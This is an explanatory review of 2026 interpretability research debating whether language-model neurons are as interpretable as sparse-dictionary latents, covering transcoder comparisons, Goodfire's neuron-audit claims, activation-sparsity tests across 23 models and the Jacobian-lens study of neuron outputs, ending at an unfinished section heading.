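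In ordinary models, many transcoder latents are close copies of neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The study treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation, and called a latent a "neuron feature" if both its input and output vectors pointed in nearly the same directions as those of a single neuron. In late layers, neuron features typically accounted for around half or more of all latent activations, though they made up a much smaller share of the latents. They were rare in early layers of two of the models.

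These latents also seem to cause much of Llama 3.1 8B's success at addition. Other researchers had traced addition in the model to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found latents that match those neurons, and removing the latents' contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94% to 31%.

The remaining latents were less stable. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 32,000 latents, about 9,800 appeared in both transcoders, and 78% of those were neuron features. With a million latents, about 22,000 appeared in both, or 2% of the total, and just under half of those were neuron features. In another type of transcoder, many stable latents matched no neuron.

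They also compared how a transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input. The similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while all the other latents together scored about 0.05. This is evidence that the other latents help the transcoder match the layer's output without reproducing how the layer computes it, though the result may not hold for larger interventions.

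One could then skip the transcoder and keep only the most active neurons on each token. This alone badly damages the model's predictions. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski added a trained linear map after the remaining neurons, the predictions stayed closer to the original model's than they did with transcoders. The transcoders still reconstructed the MLP's output much better, which suggests that some of what they reconstruct doesn't matter for the predictions. The comparison isn't quite even, because the linear map was trained partly on the model's predictions, whereas transcoders are usually trained only to match the MLP's output.

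Transcoders keep a clear advantage on very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for the transcoder latent and the neuron that best detected each. For 76% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen latent contained the phrase. This was true of the chosen neuron for almost none of the phrases, even though the chosen neurons were very good at separating texts with the phrase from texts without it. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as latents when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably harder when it included weaker ones.

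Sometimes a transcoder seems to separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it uses three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 and no neuron specific to red. The transcoder has latents that combine two to four neurons and respond specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that some polysemanticity is real and that transcoders can resolve it, though they are unsure how far the model itself represents the concepts that only the transcoder reveals.

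## Goodfire's case for neurons

The mixed neurons that Gemma 3 4B uses for "red" suggest that at least some neurons combine unrelated meanings. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that such mixtures are rarer and much less arbitrary than most of the field believes. He had helped create that belief as a co-author of *Zoom In* and of OpenAI's attempt to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL. The essay is about 26,000 words long, and he calls it informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

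### The cat and car neuron again

The essay begins with InceptionV1, the image classifier with a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers often studied such neurons by generating images with an algorithm that changes the pixels step by step until the neuron is as active as possible. InceptionV1's training images include many cats and dogs, so the algorithm tends to add whiskers and fur even when the neuron represents something else.

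*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (Gao Yunyi 高允毅, 2026), a Chinese press report on the essay, describes how Cammarata's team tried to avoid this. They forced the generated images to activate the network as real images do, and also looked for whatever suppressed the neuron most. V-shaped outlines activated it, including flames, the pointed faces of foxes, the fronts of cars and jets of water from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it.

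The fireboat is the most persuasive of these examples, because nobody would predict it from "cats and cars". It's less clear how a V shape explains the neuron's response to cat legs in *Zoom In*. A description this broad also needs testing on pictures that contain a V but might not activate the neuron.

The team also reexamined the car signal that *Zoom In* had found spread over several dog neurons. According to Gao Yunyi, they used AI agents to trace gradients through the circuit and cut connections to see what changed. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons respond to anything that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. This includes a car seen from the front, and its signal continues to later neurons that classify cars and dogs. On this account, dogs dominated the generated images only because the training data has more dogs than cars.

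Cammarata writes that this circuit was the only one of its kind he ever saw, and that he knows of no other published example. If he is right, the best-known evidence for superposition in a real network no longer holds, though that isn't evidence that superposition never happens.

### From almost none to 99–100%

The last layer of InceptionV1 was long the standard example of an uninterpretable layer. Cammarata thinks that problems in the architecture made the late layers overflow, and that weak tools then made them look even worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In this version, he found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons "easily interpretable". Gao Yunyi names ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional architecture, as one that reached more than 99%.

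This standard is fairly loose, because people can easily recognize a pattern in a neuron's activations and still be wrong about when the neuron is active, as with the unit that seemed to respond to "stop". Cammarata has put the network online, so others can judge its neurons.

Both the network and the tools changed between the "almost none" and 99–100% results. According to Gao Yunyi, the new tools alone made many more of the original network's neurons interpretable, so the architecture can't explain the whole improvement. But Cammarata says that the original architecture still produces messy late layers when he retrains it. The result shows that a capable image classifier can have interpretable neurons throughout, but not that every network does.

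### Ten neurons instead of 480

Cammarata also tested what happens when a network has too few neurons, which is when superposition should appear. He trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small versions, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while larger versions have separate neurons for specific kinds.

Gao Yunyi describes a more extreme test on an early layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata cut the layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The network has no residual stream, so information can't bypass this layer. All ten neurons had clear interpretations, and each covered more than the original neurons did. One neuron for curves and rings detected the curves that ten neurons had previously detected at different angles.

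This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't always make a network combine unrelated things. But it's a weaker test of superposition than it may seem, because superposition appeared in Elhage and colleagues' toy models only when features were rare. Curves and circles appear in most photographs, so the toy models might well predict what Cammarata found. A layer that represents thousands of rare objects would be a better test.

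Gao Yunyi also reports that SAE latents responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. But a broad unit isn't necessarily hard to interpret, since a unit for all vehicles is just as easy to describe as one for red trams. In experiments by Colin and colleagues, people found learned directions somewhat clearer than neurons in two other image classifiers, though those directions didn't come from an SAE.

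For language models, Linsefors gives a different kind of evidence against superposition in neurons. Goodfire's VPD method, which breaks a model's MLPs into components, found fewer live components than the MLPs have neurons. If the MLPs stored many more things than they have neurons, we would expect VPD to find more components than neurons, unless it missed many.

### How a neuron could acquire several meanings

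Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls *recursive generalization*. A neuron starts with one meaning, extends to something related, and then to something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

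Under superposition, a network could combine its concepts in many almost equally good ways, so knowing one of a neuron's meanings barely helps us predict the others. Under recursive generalization, each meaning is sensibly related to another, and a researcher can follow the connections.

One problem is that people can connect almost any two things in enough steps. In one of Gao Yunyi's illustrations, a neuron responds first to rapeseed flowers, then to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. But rapeseed and broccoli are also closely related plants, and someone looking for a connection could have used that instead.

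A better check is to watch the neuron during training. If the explanation is right, it should respond to "iy" before "diy", and to "diy" before "do it yourself". Cammarata says that he has watched neurons develop during training and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, including in the least interpretable neurons he could find in a retrained InceptionV1. A count of how often meanings appear in the expected order, across a random sample of neurons, would be more convincing.

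*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites Goodfire's idea as a reason to study neurons and their circuits directly. But whether a neuron's meanings are connected makes little difference to its automated score. A description that mentions only "iy" will miss "do it yourself" in either case, which lowers the score.

### The 90% estimate

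The essay's main numbers for language models come from audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, which Cammarata calls preliminary. He estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

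Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. It makes sense to count them separately, since they push the output in opposite directions. But the claim that 90% of poles have one main job is weaker than the claim that 90% of neurons do. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would have one main job in only about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9), and many of those neurons would have a different job for each pole.

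The estimate also depends on how much of the activation range is included. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for the Titanic, which also activates weakly on stories of other voyages and steam engines. It seemed to activate on some unrelated text too, but many of these activations came just before the word "boat". The tool didn't detect this pattern because it only used the preceding text.

Cammarata also looked at some sets of neurons more closely. He estimates that about 97% of these neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures when considering only strong activations, but says that the samples were relatively small. He doesn't think a single score matters much, and included one because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

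He contrasts the 90% with two results from 2023. Neurons in Anthropic's one-layer model had a median score of 0 out of 14, and OpenAI found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But those tests were different from his. Anthropic's rater judged every part of the activation range, and OpenAI required descriptions to predict activations on new text. We can't tell how much of the gap comes from each of three causes: different models, better tools and a more lenient standard.

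The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) includes two objections to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Cammarata similarly calls it a "working hypothesis". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks it gives the public an unrealistic picture, because researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

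Hilton's objection is compatible with the 90% estimate, because someone could know what every neuron responds to and still not know how hundreds of thousands of them work together to produce an answer.

### Zeroing the weak activations

In November, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic tests on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one. A router picks a few experts for each token, and a shared expert processes every token. The neurons are the hidden units of these experts.

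Tigges and colleagues first tested whether weak activations matter. They kept the strongest activations in each layer on each token, set the rest to zero and measured how much the model's loss rose. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% raised the loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, explains that the experts the router picks have 4,096 neurons in each layer, and that the researchers kept 320 of them and left the shared expert untouched.

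Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If the loss was 2.0, for example, a 2.9% increase would bring it to 2.058. The model would then give the correct token about 6% less probability than before, on a geometric average. This makes the model worse, but not by much for a change that removes more than nine tenths of the activations.

EleutherAI's comparison had no such test, so it couldn't show whether top-k sparsification removed anything the model needs. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence at the extremes of their range, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

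However, particular abilities can deteriorate even when average loss changes little. Tigges and colleagues discuss restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably those in which both factors of a gated neuron are negative. These activations are usually small because the gate is nearly closed. If reasoning depends on them, some weak activations are more important than we would infer from the average loss.

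### The same test on 23 models

The figure of 92.2% comes from one model, and it leaves out the shared expert. If this expert has 512 neurons in each layer, which would fit the numbers in the reply, the true share of neurons kept is

$$\frac{320 + 512}{4{,}096 + 512} \approx 18\%$$

inneratom-ai also ranked the neurons of all the active experts together, including the shared one. The model then needed 12% of them to keep the increase in loss within 2.9%.

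The main experiment in the reply applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which have one large MLP in each layer, and six were mixture-of-experts models. Larger dense models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest.

Larger models still needed more neurons, because the total number of neurons grew faster than the share needed fell. The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest and needs about 20 times as many (36 × 21.5 / 37.9). The table gives the total number of neurons needed per token, across all layers, in the smallest and largest model of each dense family.

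| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the difference between families comes from the range of sizes. The largest Gemma 3 model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, compared with 4 times for Granite.

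Whether this makes neurons "sparse" depends on the purpose. The falling share supports Goodfire's claim that most neurons matter little on any one token. But nobody can inspect 286,000 neurons to understand one prediction, and the number is growing. The circuits that Arora and colleagues found are much smaller, at about 200 neurons, because they only have to explain the choice between two verb forms.

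The test may also overstate how many neurons are needed, because mean ablation might do less harm than setting the activations to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski used a trained linear map to repair much of the damage from harsher pruning. The reply doesn't include a corresponding number of SAE latents, so we can't tell from it whether latents would do better within the same limit.

### How EleutherAI's cutoffs compare

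EleutherAI kept far fewer neurons than any of these models needed. The table shows the shares, assuming that EleutherAI's neurons were the 14,336 hidden units in each layer of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives each share as a number of neurons in a layer of that size.

| Experiment | Share kept | Neurons in a layer of 14,336 |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, k = 32 | 0.22% | 32 |
| EleutherAI, k = 256 | 1.8% | 256 |
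| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, without the shared expert | 7.8% | 1,120 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, all active experts ranked together | 12% | about 1,700 |
| Gemma 3, largest model | 21.5% | about 3,100 |
| Gemma 3, smallest model | 37.9% | about 5,400 |

The models are different, so we can't calculate the right k for Gemma 2 or Llama from this table. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 12 times the share that EleutherAI kept at k = 256, and nearly 100 times the share it kept at k = 32. EleutherAI's neuron scores therefore probably cover only a small part of the activity that the models rely on.

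This makes it harder to explain why the neurons scored so badly. Tigges and colleagues find that strong activations are the easiest to describe, and EleutherAI tested only activations that were among the strongest on their token. If weak activations were the main problem, these neurons should have done well.

Part of the reason may be that EleutherAI ranked neurons against each other, which can keep activations that are ordinary for a given neuron. Tigges and colleagues' percentiles measure how extreme an activation is within a neuron's own range. EleutherAI also seems to have attempted each description only once, and its ranking may have left out strongly negative activations.

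Another possible reason is that neurons are more specialized in mixture-of-experts models than in dense models. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a test with two-word phrases. In dense models, the text that most strongly activated the neuron chosen for a phrase almost never contained that phrase, but it did for 20.1% of phrases in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model.

The router may be responsible for some of this. A neuron in an expert only processes the tokens that the router sends to that expert, and this sorting can make the neuron seem selective. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with k-means, a simple clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective on these groups as on the router's. The reply doesn't include this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the result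 may not apply there.

### Grouping activations by their circuits

A neuron's strong activations could still represent several unrelated things. To study this, Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive each activation and which later neurons it affects. These connections form a small circuit around the neuron, called a subcircuit. They then cluster the neuron's subcircuits and call each cluster a *mode*.

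One of Goodfire's examples is a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. From the texts alone, it is debatable whether this neuron is polysemantic. The two might be related through the weather, since Colorado has tornadoes, or the neuron might respond partly to spelling, since "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado". Circuits can help decide between these explanations. The connection is probably one of meaning if weather neurons drive the activation on "tornado", and one of spelling if neurons for word fragments drive it.

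The neuron's output vector is the same in both modes, so later neurons need information from other neurons to distinguish text about Colorado from text about a tornado. In two case studies, Tigges and colleagues examine how models resolve such ambiguities.

They find that most neurons have either one mode or one that is far more important than the rest. The other neurons have only a few important modes, and they accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. "Most" is a more cautious claim than Cammarata's 90%, and it is also a different kind of claim, because a mode's importance depends on its causal effect. A neuron that responds to many things can still count as having one main mode if its other responses hardly affect the model.

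Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar structure in the texts themselves. When they included weaker activations, a neuron's texts often formed several groups, each with its own clear theme. One would expect this if neurons have a few distinct meanings rather than many unrelated ones.

The number of modes also depends on the method, because clustering finds groups in almost any data and finds fewer at coarser settings. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random directions as baselines. A random direction combines many neurons, so it should take part in many unrelated circuits. If random directions had as few modes as neurons, the small number would mostly reflect the clustering and would be very weak evidence about neurons.

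However, random directions are a weak baseline. Latents also easily beat them in EleutherAI's scores, so outscoring random directions doesn't show that neurons are better units than latents.

### What the descriptions can predict

Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to write the neuron descriptions. The agents could run experiments on a neuron instead of only reading a fixed set of passages. A judge model then used each description in several tests.

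In the detection test, the judge predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This result is hard to compare with EleutherAI's median detection scores of 0.59 for Gemma's top 32 neurons and 0.74 for latents, because the studies used different models and methods. EleutherAI gave weak activations as much weight as strong ones, while Tigges and colleagues focus on a neuron's important activations. Their agents could also investigate a neuron before describing it, whereas EleutherAI's explainer saw 40 passages.

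Random text is also easy to tell apart from activating text, as it was for EleutherAI, so a description as broad as "places in the western United States" might get a high score for the Colorado neuron.

The reported results don't include SAE latents on the same tests. Latents might also reach 95% if agents described them and the test focused on their strongest activations. So the result shows that many neurons have useful descriptions, but not that neurons are as interpretable as latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that the range of activations tested matters a lot, since neurons matched transcoder latents at the strongest activations but did worse over the full range.

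The simulation test is more informative. It resembles OpenAI's simulation scoring but measures the predictions by their effect. The researchers first ablate the neuron, which makes the language model's predictions worse. They then put the simulated activations in its place and measure how much of the damage this repairs. Suppose that ablation raises the loss by 0.010, and that at most 0.008 of this can be restored. If the simulated activations restore 0.0058, the score is

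$$\frac{0.0058}{0.008} \approx 73\%$$

Tigges and colleagues got this score for strong activations. Unlike a correlation, it gives little weight to mistakes that don't affect the model. It also requires predictions of how active the neuron is on each token, which detection doesn't. But the network still supplies the neuron's output vector and does all the later computation, so a person could simulate a neuron well without understanding what its output does.

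The judge could also use the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture what increases a neuron's activation, but weaker evidence that they cover all of the neuron's modes, since a text about Colorado could activate the neuron that strongly even if the description left out tornadoes.

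All of these results depend on which texts Goodfire used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a LessWrong user called testingthewaters asks what those prompts and documents were, and whether Goodfire's descriptions would work on unusual inputs, such as nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens that make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. testingthewaters also proposes that an explanation should help someone predict the model's behavior better than just reading the prompt would.

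Testing on unusual inputs is especially important for modes. A rare mode adds little to average loss and seldom appears in random passages, so a description can omit it and still score well. If that mode is common in jailbreaks, the description would fail when people most want to know what the model is doing.

Neither side has settled how many neurons have one main function. inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90% estimate in a separate labeling study, and has invited Goodfire to point out mistakes in the sparsity study.

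## Reading neurons by what they write: the Anthropic Fellows study

Most attempts to interpret a neuron start with the texts that activate it. Later in November 2026, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap instead asked what a neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. Shone did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which brings researchers to Anthropic to work on safety projects.

In Part 1, Shone and Dunlap answer three objections to interpreting neurons: a single neuron often activates on unrelated inputs, the representation of a concept can change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They accept much of the evidence behind these objections but argue that it doesn't show that neurons are uninterpretable, because it leaves out what each neuron contributes to the output.

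A neuron's output is easier to study than its input in one respect, because its output vector doesn't change with the text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vector is always the same 4,096 numbers. A neuron's activation depends on all the preceding text, and a researcher's explanation of it can change with the collection of texts used. Shone and Dunlap still needed a way to turn the output vector's 4,096 numbers into an explanation in words.

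### The Jacobian lens

The Fellows used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The lens estimates which words any given vector in the residual stream makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

A small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ passes through all the later layers and changes the final one. If the change is small enough, the relationship is roughly linear, and a matrix of derivatives (a Jacobian) describes it. This matrix differs from text to text, so the method averages it over a thousand prompts:

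$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $t'$ is the same token or a later one. The model's own output matrix, $W_U$, then converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For a neuron with activation $a$ and output vector $w$, the scores are, apart from normalization,

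$$a \, W_U J_\ell \, w$$

Sorting them gives a list of the words that the neuron promotes.

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction for one token. In a small example, the residual stream has two dimensions, the vocabulary has three tokens, and a neuron's output vector is (1, −0.5). A token's score is the dot product of its direction with the output vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation.

| Word | Direction | Score at activation 1 | Score at activation −2 | Score at activation 0.1 |
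|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | (−0.8, 0.1) | −0.85 | 1.70 | −0.09 |
| Paul | (−0.3, 0.4) | −0.50 | 1.00 | −0.05 |
| seven | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0.04 |

If this neuron's large activations are all negative, it promotes "John". Someone who read the output vector without checking the sign of the activation would think it promotes "seven".

An older method, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and applies $W_U$ directly. This works well in the last few layers but gets worse in earlier layers, where a vector still has many layers to pass through before the output.

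There is good evidence that the J-lens detects information the model uses. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high on the lens's list. When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" part of the activations with an equal amount of "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". But that experiment concerned whole activations, to which thousands of neurons contribute. A single neuron's output is much smaller, so Shone and Dunlap also tested their interpretations by switching neurons off.

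### John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel

The neuron that promotes "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel author is number 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The description of this neuron may leave out the name because of how Choi and colleagues produced their descriptions. Their explainer looks for what the marked tokens have in common, but a neuron that helps predict a word has to be active before the word appears. In "The fourth Gospel is traditionally attributed to John", the mark would be on "to" or somewhere earlier. Across many passages, the marks would fall on unrelated words in unrelated texts, and the name they have in common would come just after them. The same problem arose with "boat" and Cammarata's Titanic neuron.

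Giving the explainer the following word too would help with this neuron, but not with one that promotes a word the model doesn't end up producing, or one that affects a word many tokens later. The J-lens covers these cases because it estimates the neuron's effect directly.

Interpreting a neuron from its output vector still requires knowing enough about its inputs to decide which way to read the list. The "John" neuron's activations are positive only when the gate's input is negative. Swish never goes below about −0.28 there, so the positive activations are usually small and the negative ones matter more.

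The example also comes from an easy part of the model. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a neuron in layer 28 has only a few layers after it, and its effect is likely to be a word. A neuron in layer 12 might instead supply an intermediate result that several later layers transform, which a list of words could describe less well.

### Two unrelated concepts at once

Shone and Dunlap's main finding in Part 1 is that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

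This is consistent with the evidence that neurons activate on unrelated texts, because many unrelated questions have the same answer. "Seven" is the number of days in a week, the sum of three and four, and the number of wonders of the ancient world. A neuron that promoted "seven" in all these contexts would output a single concept, but it would look polysemantic to someone reading the passages and would get a poor detection score unless the explainer identified the connection. Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a *context-gated steering vector* because its input side determines when the vector is added, while the vector itself doesn't change.

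The finding is more interesting than it may sound, because superposition would lead us to expect mixed outputs. If a layer spreads each concept over several neurons and shares those neurons among many concepts, each neuron's output vector has to serve all of them. The unwanted parts must then cancel out or be small enough to tolerate. Three neurons and two words are enough to show the cancellation:

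| Neuron | Effect on "John" | Effect on "copper" |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | +1 |

When "John" fits the text, neurons A and B are active, and their effects add up to +2 for "John" and 0 for "copper". When "copper" fits, A and C are active, and the totals are 0 for "John" and +2 for "copper". The layer's output contains only the right concept in both cases, but neuron A always adds two unrelated concepts. If language models worked like this, the audit should have found many neurons like A.

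So the result is evidence against one form of superposition in neurons, which description scores can't provide. But it would be weaker evidence against a more extreme form. If a neuron's output vector contained small amounts of fifty concepts, the J-lens would produce a jumbled list, with no two concepts standing out. Whether such a neuron counts against the claim depends on how one treats outputs that nobody can read, and we can't tell from the 1% figure alone how common those are.

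It also matters that the 1% is a share of cases, not of neurons. Suppose 5% of neurons had mixed outputs but appeared in the sample only a fifth as often as the others. They would then make up about 1% of the cases:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.2}{0.05 \times 0.2 + 0.95} \approx 1\%$$

Counting cases is reasonable for understanding what a model does on typical text, but it would be less reassuring to someone worried about rare behavior.

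Shone and Dunlap's figure isn't comparable to Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, so it doesn't show that neurons are ten times cleaner than he estimated. A neuron that promotes "John" for two unrelated reasons passes their test, but an audit of its inputs might well count two jobs. The modes that Tigges and colleagues found differ from both, because they depend on the earlier and later neurons in each circuit.

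### The same vector in other layers

The objection about layers is that the same direction might mean "John" in layer 28 and something else in layer 15. Researchers would then need a separate dictionary for each layer, and it would make little sense to compare one neuron's output vector with the input vector of a neuron several layers later.

Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. If a vector has a similar effect wherever it enters the residual stream, its meaning doesn't depend much on the layer. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

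This finding is compatible with the J-lens if most of the change in what directions mean happens late. The J-lens exists because the logit lens gives poor results in earlier layers, and it would not need a Jacobian if directions kept their meaning all the way through. Suppose layers 10 to 25 all use the same direction for "John", and the last few layers convert it into the direction that $W_U$ reads. Moving a vector from layer 10 to layer 20 would then make no difference, but the logit lens would misread it in both places. In Claude models, the J-lens's lists do switch in the last few layers from the concepts a model is working with to the token it is about to produce.

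If neurons in most layers write in shared coordinates, researchers can compare their outputs directly across layers. With SAEs, researchers usually train one per layer and then have to work out which latents in different layers correspond.

### Facts spread over many neurons

Shone and Dunlap agree that facts are distributed, because making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But they find that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, and that the model recalls it through several interpretable paths.

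A fact can be spread across several neurons that are each still interpretable on their own. If five neurons each add 1 to the score for "Austin", and "Austin" is ahead of the next answer by 2.5, switching off any one of them leaves "Austin" ahead by 1.5. It takes switching off three to change the answer. Each neuron still promotes "Austin", so a researcher could interpret it separately. In the example with "John" and "copper", by contrast, neuron A makes sense only together with B or C.

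The neurons that Arora and colleagues picked for the Dallas question are like this, but they were picked partly because they had readable descriptions.

"Related to the fact" is a fairly easy standard to meet, because many neurons active on a question about Texas will have something to do with Texas, whether or not they help with the answer. The claim is therefore most convincing if the neurons that change the answer are more closely related to the fact than other neurons active on the same question. A fact that takes dozens of neurons to remove is also still hard to edit or delete, even if someone can interpret them all.

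### Detecting harmful text and steering

If neurons are as readable as Part 1 suggests, researchers should be able to pick useful ones from their descriptions alone. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this on open-weight models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons by their most strongly activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens lists, using a Claude agent in some cases and a simple similarity search in others. Neither method needed labeled examples of the target behavior.

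The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods for steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to change a model's behavior.

A detector uses only a neuron's activation, so it works better when the inputs that activate the neuron are easy to characterize. Steering uses only the neuron's output vector, and the experimenter decides when to add it, so it doesn't matter which inputs activate the neuron. This may partly explain why neurons compared better with trained methods on steering than on detection.

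Good results with chosen neurons are only weak evidence about the average neuron, because with so many to choose from, a few might be good detectors even if most were useless. But a good detector is only helpful if people can find it without labels, and here the descriptions and word lists were enough to do that. This is a practical test of interpretability, and it is harder to do well on by accident than detection on random text.

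Shone and Dunlap name SAEs among the trained tools that neurons might replace, along with probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations) and steering vectors. But their summary of the results gives no separate result for SAE latents, so it doesn't establish that neurons are better than latents at either task. There is some indirect reason to think latents wouldn't be far ahead. Neurons roughly matched the trained methods on steering, and Arora and colleagues point out that supervised methods often outperform sparse dictionaries such as SAEs in applications. However, the comparisons used different models and tasks, and a latent for a specific kind of harmful text might detect it better than any neuron.

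### What a list of words leaves out

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it can't distinguish different meanings of the same token. "John" could be the program or the evangelist, and a list of tokens doesn't show which. Similarly, a neuron that added "bank" for both rivers and money would appear to contribute one concept. This hardly matters in the last layers, where the model only has to produce the word, but it matters a lot in a middle layer, because later layers use the intended meaning.

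A reader can also make the opposite mistake and count one concept as two unrelated ones. Many concepts take more than one token, so a neuron for hot dogs might have "hot" and "dog" at the top of its list, and the reader might not connect them. The basic J-lens can't represent phrases, though there are extensions for them.

Some of what a model computes may never appear as a word. In an experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. It correctly continued with "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When the model was asked which part of speech came next, "adjective" did appear, though the model evidently used the property both times.

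Most of the model's processing seems to be hidden in this way. When the researchers rebuilt activations from small sets of the lens's directions, typically no more than 25 at a time, they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. For vectors that represent a particular concept, the median was 6–7%. That small part had most of the influence on what the model reported. Swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger remainder. The model could still write fluently and parse its input when the researchers suppressed the small part.

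These figures come from Claude models and describe activations and concept vectors. The outputs of Llama's neurons might be easier to put into words, especially in late layers. But if the same pattern holds, a J-lens audit mainly covers the part of a neuron's output that the model could talk about. A neuron might add one clear concept to that part and also contribute to grammar or bookkeeping in ways the audit would miss.

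The J-lens's lists are also noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the Claude models' layers. In a 32-layer model, that would be about the first ten layers, where neurons tend to process spelling and short phrases. The 1% figure is therefore least informative for those layers.

Averaging can also hide a neuron's rarer effects. If a vector raises the score of "John" by 2 in every context and the score of "Denver" by 10 in one context out of a hundred, the average effect on "Denver" is 0.1. The lens would list "John" and probably not "Denver", although the effect on "Denver" is five times as large when it occurs.

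Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, address a related weakness, which is that some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives that corrupt the average. Their J++ lens sorts the activations in each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. It also filters out spurious words. The J++ lens was more reliable than the original at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Since it is still one matrix per layer, one could repeat the neuron audit with it fairly easily. Removing spurious words would make some neurons look cleaner, but a more accurate lens might also reveal second concepts that noise had hidden, so the audit's result could change in either direction.

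### Who decides what is related

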